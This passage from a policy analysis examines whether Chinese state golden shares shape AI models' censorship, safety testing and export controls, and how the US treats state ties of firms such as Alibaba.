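The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that some of the drop may be ordinary caution about contentious claims, but caution can hardly explain a 78-point drop. DeepSeek had its small state shareholder by July 2026, so this test is weaker evidence than the 2025 audit on whether ownership matters.

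GLM 5.2 is the exception. It wrote China-critical posts almost as readily as harmless ones, even though its developer, Zhipu, is subject to the same Chinese rules as DeepSeek and has more state capital. Those rules apply to services for the mainland public, but the researchers accessed all the models through OpenRouter, an American intermediary. Developers seem to have considerable freedom to decide how much censorship to build into the models foreigners use.

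### Qwen and Doubao

*InfoOps Bench* includes no model from ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen on ten questions about Taiwan's status, asked in both Chinese and English. Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both languages. DeepSeek's chat model scored five in Chinese and one in English.

These scores need some care, partly because Ko, who did most of the scoring, is a member of Taiwan's legislature. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. Certain phrases, such as "One China principle", meant an automatic fail, so an answer that merely reported Beijing's position in those words would fail. Ko suspects that Chinese developers deliberately optimised their models to spread Beijing's view among English speakers, but ten questions are far too few to establish that.

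*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) provides a more useful comparison, covering two models from groups with a golden share and two from companies with none on record. The figures are for explicit refusals of requests in English.

| Model | Golden share in the group? | Refusals, China | Refusals, foreign countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | Yes | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Yes | 70.8% | 12.5% |
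| DeepSeek | None reported | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | None reported | 84.7% | 11.1% |

Models from the groups with golden shares have both the highest and the lowest refusal rates on requests about China. The average refusal rate is 85% for these groups and 88% for the other two. Doubao stands out mainly because it also refuses most requests about foreign countries, which seems to reflect general caution at ByteDance.

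Still, comparing two models on each side can't show that the golden share has no effect of its own. ByteDance and Alibaba differ from the start-ups in size, audience and legal exposure, and Alibaba's golden shares have no known link to Qwen. The cleanest test would compare one company's model before and after the state bought its share. That is impossible for Doubao because the state got its board seat in 2021, before the model existed. None of these studies includes Tencent's Hunyuan.

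### Filters and weights

A company can make a chatbot withhold an answer through a filter or through training. A filter, like the one in Quark's assistant, is separate from the model, and the company can change it within minutes. Training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, therefore gets the trained behaviour but not the company's filter.

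Chinese developers use both training and filters. Moonshot's API returned an error message for 55 of the 200 requests for Kimi K3 to write posts critical of China, so a filter was plainly blocking them. Even if Kimi had written all 55 posts, it would have complied with only about half of the 200 requests, compared with 88% of requests for posts making harmless claims. Something else also lowered compliance, probably training, although Quelle and colleagues could not separate training from filters that leave no trace.

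The evidence on Qwen is clearer. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tested an open-weight Qwen3-Next model without going through an Alibaba app. The model still refused politically sensitive questions or answered them with the government's line, so that behaviour must be in the weights. One would also expect this behaviour from a standard that tests raw output and penalises silence about China.

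Golden shares, if they have any effect, are more likely to affect the filters than the weights. A developer sets the weights during training, constrained by the filing tests, while filter rules are closer to an editor in chief's daily work. The studies of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Qwen3-Next would miss much of any such effect, because the researchers used APIs or downloaded weights. Researchers could test for it better by putting the same questions to the Doubao app on a phone in mainland China, ideally on the day after a political scandal.

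## What does state influence mean for AI safety and for agreements with other countries?

China's rules are much stricter about what a chatbot says than about what it could help somebody do. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a "security assessment" can sound broader than it is. The one for model filing is mainly about content. The golden shares have no known connection to the separate dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control.

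### What developers have to test

The national standard for model filing lists 31 risks, but cyberattack, biological misuse and loss of human control are not among them. A model that explained how to spread a pathogen might still fail under a broader category, such as the promotion of terrorism. But the developer doesn't have to find out how much the model could actually help someone do it.

The test also suits content better than these other dangers. A 90% pass mark is a reasonable way to limit how often a model produces offensive content, but an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer. Loss of control is even harder to test with a list of questions, because it concerns what a system does when it carries out tasks on its own.

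Other Chinese policies are broader but vaguer. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites government guidelines that call for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Separate guidelines on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, make "safety and controllability" a basic principle. The article mentions no test that a developer must pass under either set of guidelines.

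Some Chinese researchers test models for dangerous knowledge. According to Chen and Gu, a data company and a Shanghai university, rather than the models' developers, asked 38 Chinese and foreign models 313 high-risk science and technology questions. Chen and Gu do not give the scores.

There is less evidence about the developers' own tests. In 2026 a committee of the World Internet Conference, a body founded by the Chinese state, visited Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and three cybersecurity firms. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) reports that these companies run internal safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The article is openly hostile to Chinese regulation, doesn't explain which dangers the testers look for, and doesn't list ByteDance or Tencent among the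 companies visited. Alibaba apparently tests its models, but the article gives no results that would show whether Qwen could help with a cyberattack.

Published accounts of the golden shares, including those from the Financial Times and Sayari, describe no case of a state-appointed director intervening over any of these dangers. This is only weak evidence that none has, because board discussions are private. But directors such as Wu Shugang and Jin Jun came from internet regulation and state media, which suggests that they have other priorities.

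### Models that never reach the public

In theory, a board seat is most useful for models that a company uses only internally, because these are exempt from filing. Such a model can still be dangerous, because someone could steal it or it could do damage while working on the company's own systems.

A director might first hear of the model when the company budgets for the chips and data centres that a large training run needs. If the board has to approve the spending, it will probably ask what the money is for. The director could then ask whether anyone had tested the model for hacking skills, argue for a delay and vote against the investment.

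At ByteDance, the other two directors on the board could probably outvote the state's director, and the board may never consider a training run that another ByteDance company pays for. At Alibaba, a state director in the entertainment or browsing business has little reason to hear about the next version of Qwen.

Officials can also ask developers directly about their projects. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes meetings the Ministry of Commerce held with leading AI companies over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Alibaba and ByteDance attended, as did Zhipu, which has no reported golden share. A director could still give officials early warning by telling them which projects to ask about.

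### Controls on money, technology and access

The state's control over foreign deals doesn't depend on shares either. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to The Straits Times.

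New rules in June gave officials the power to review overseas investments and transfers on national security grounds, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). The rules also cover sending technical experts and running training programmes abroad, so a company can't avoid them by exporting its engineers' knowledge instead of its code.

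At the talks with developers, officials discussed going much further by restricting both closed and open-weight models, limiting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups, and making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. Reuters' sources said that the scope was undecided and that the limits might apply only to future models. There is little alternative for open-weight models that are already available to anyone, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

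The sources did not know how the limits would work, but Reuters pointed to a discussion among Chinese legal experts in May. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. For the most sensitive models, they proposed either banning public release or allowing developers to offer them only inside China.

The government published a more concrete proposal on 16 October, a draft list of technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

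China's draft export controls treat transferring a technology differently from selling access to it. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some digital services would stay outside the controls on large models. A foreign customer might therefore still be able to use a Chinese model over the internet even if the developer could not export the underlying technology.

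Another set of investment rules, which took effect on 1 December, lets Beijing bar foreign companies from doing business in China if they harm the rights of Chinese investors, according to Kommersant's *Китай ужесточил надзор за зарубежными инвестициями* (2026). The rules are not specific to AI, but the planning agency's examples of harm include demands that the Chinese side hand over technology.

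### Xi's speech and the security minister's essay

Beijing presents itself diplomatically as a supporter of international AI governance. In Chen and Gu's paraphrase, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI development. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security, a familiar Chinese complaint about US technology controls. That complaint is less convincing because Global Times defends China's own export proposals on national security grounds.

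The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out the dangers in an essay on 13 September. It appeared in a magazine run by the CAC. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial site, gives Chen's six risks:

- Hostile forces could use deepfakes and fake accounts to spread political rumours.
- AI is making cyberattacks cheaper and easier. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
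- Foreign spies could gather more data, and Chinese users could leak secrets to foreign AI products.
- Countries that lead in AI could use "national security" as a reason to hold others back.
- Biased or opaque algorithms could disrupt society faster than the law can respond.
- AI is changing warfare.

The security minister's list of six dangers puts political security first and leaves out loss of human control. The omission does not show that Beijing ignores that danger, since a security minister will naturally write about enemies and spies. Still, the filing standard also puts political content first.

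The essay came out as leading US technology executives were calling for slower AI development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the calls. Chen's fourth risk suggests why, since a government that sees US security policy as a way to hold China back will probably suspect that a proposed slowdown has the same purpose. The essay also treats innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement", as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

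Cyberattacks look like the most promising subject for an agreement because both governments are worried about them. But each is largely worried about the other, so their fears could lead to an arms race as easily as to a treaty. Chinese officials fear that Washington could use Mythos against China, according to two of Reuters' sources, and the founder of the Chinese security firm 360 has responded that China needs its own Mythos.

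### Could Beijing keep a promise, and could anyone check?

If China and the United States agreed that no company would train a model above a certain size without a safety test, Beijing would be well placed to make Chinese companies comply. It already decides which chatbots may launch, it undid a $2 billion takeover, and it can call the main developers to a meeting. A Chinese commitment could therefore be more reliable than a voluntary promise from a company that may change its mind.

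This argument shows that Beijing could enforce an agreement, but not that it would. Beijing wants Chinese developers to catch up with American ones, and a strict limit would slow them down. Such a limit would also require new rules, because current rules exempt models that companies keep in-house. Golden shares would do little to fill that gap.

But state power gives foreigners reason to doubt promises made by the companies themselves, even sincere ones. If ByteDance promised foreign regulators that it would report every serious incident involving Doubao, Beijing could order it to stay silent. If leaking AI technology became a national security offence, an engineer who showed test results to foreign inspectors might risk prosecution.

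American companies have a milder version of this problem. The US government didn't need a share in Anthropic to order it, in June 2026, to keep foreign nationals off its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone, and customers abroad lost access regardless of what they had been promised. The government later lifted the controls on Fable.

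Both arguments can be right because they concern different promises. Foreign governments have good reason to seek commitments directly from Beijing, and to want a way to check them without relying on the word of the state or the company.

Golden shares would do little to help other countries verify an agreement. A state-appointed director might tell Beijing whether a company was complying, but outsiders would learn only what Beijing chose to pass on. The terms of the golden shares at Alibaba and Tencent are not public. The one small benefit is that company records show when an apparent official joins a board, which would make it harder for Beijing to deny knowing about a project the board had approved. Real verification would need something like access to data centres or the right to test the models.

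### How Washington treats state ties

The United States already restricts Chinese AI companies over their alleged ties to the state, but golden shares are not among the reported reasons. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies", which now has 188 entries. Tencent has been on the list since 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

The Pentagon gave two main grounds for listing Alibaba. It called the company a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base" because of an alleged affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (Stempel and Chiacu, 2026). It also alleged an indirect affiliation with SASAC, the agency that supervises state-owned companies. Neither body is the known holder of a golden share in Alibaba, but the press reports don't explain the alleged link to SASAC, so it could include a shareholding.

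A White House memo alleged in November 2025 that Alibaba gave the Chinese military technological support against targets in the United States. The memo did not specify the targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025).

Alibaba sued on 23 June. It argued in its petition that the decision had "no basis in fact or law", according to ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026). Alibaba said that it had an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with SASAC. It added that every company operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate". The company also claimed violations of due process and free speech, according to Dang's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba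 owns.

The point about regulators works well for the industry ministry, which has authority over Alibaba but no reported stake in it. It would work less well for the CAC, which looks more like an affiliate because its fund owns 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary and an apparent official sits on the board. Even so, a stake in a company linked to video and web browsing is weak evidence of the military ties that the Pentagon's list is supposed to identify.

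The listing bars Alibaba from US defence contracts, and from 2027 the restrictions should also cover Alibaba products that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers. A related law led Washington lobbying firms to drop Alibaba as a client. In October a federal judge ruled that the government can't deny companies Pentagon contracts merely because their lobbyists also work for Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). The ruling left Alibaba on the list. In 2025 the drone maker DJI lost a case against its own listing, and it has appealed.

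Other US restrictions don't follow state shareholdings closely either. Of the five start-ups that WireScreen examined, only Zhipu was marked as on a US restriction list in February 2025, although Moonshot has far more state capital by WireScreen's count. US limits on outbound investment depend on country and technology, and already cover certain American investments in Chinese AI. In October the Treasury proposed extending them to fields such as supercomputing, and Beijing called the proposal discriminatory, according to ChinaTechNews' *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026). American investors in Chinese AI would still face the limits if the state sold its 1% of ByteDance's Beijing company.
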